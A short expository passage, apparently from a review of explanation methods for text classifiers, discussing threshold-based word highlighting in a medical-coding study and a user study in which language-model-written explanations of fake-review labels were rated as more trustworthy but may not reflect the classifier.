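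A fixed number of highlights can still be too many for one text and too few for another. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) studies explanations of medical codes assigned to clinical documents, and highlights every word whose score exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data. Some explanations are therefore empty, which is less misleading than a top-ten list filled with words that hardly matter. The 61 test documents contain 586 passages of evidence, almost ten per document, so five words would often be too few.

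Written explanations are easier to read than highlights, but they may not describe the classifier. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate two kinds of explanation for why a system had labelled product reviews as fake or genuine. Explanations written by a language model were rated higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction and trust. However, the language model had been told to judge each review itself, using cues that people had mentioned in interviews, and then to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so the ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed. A written explanation of a long text should at least identify the sentences it relies on, so that a user can delete them and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.
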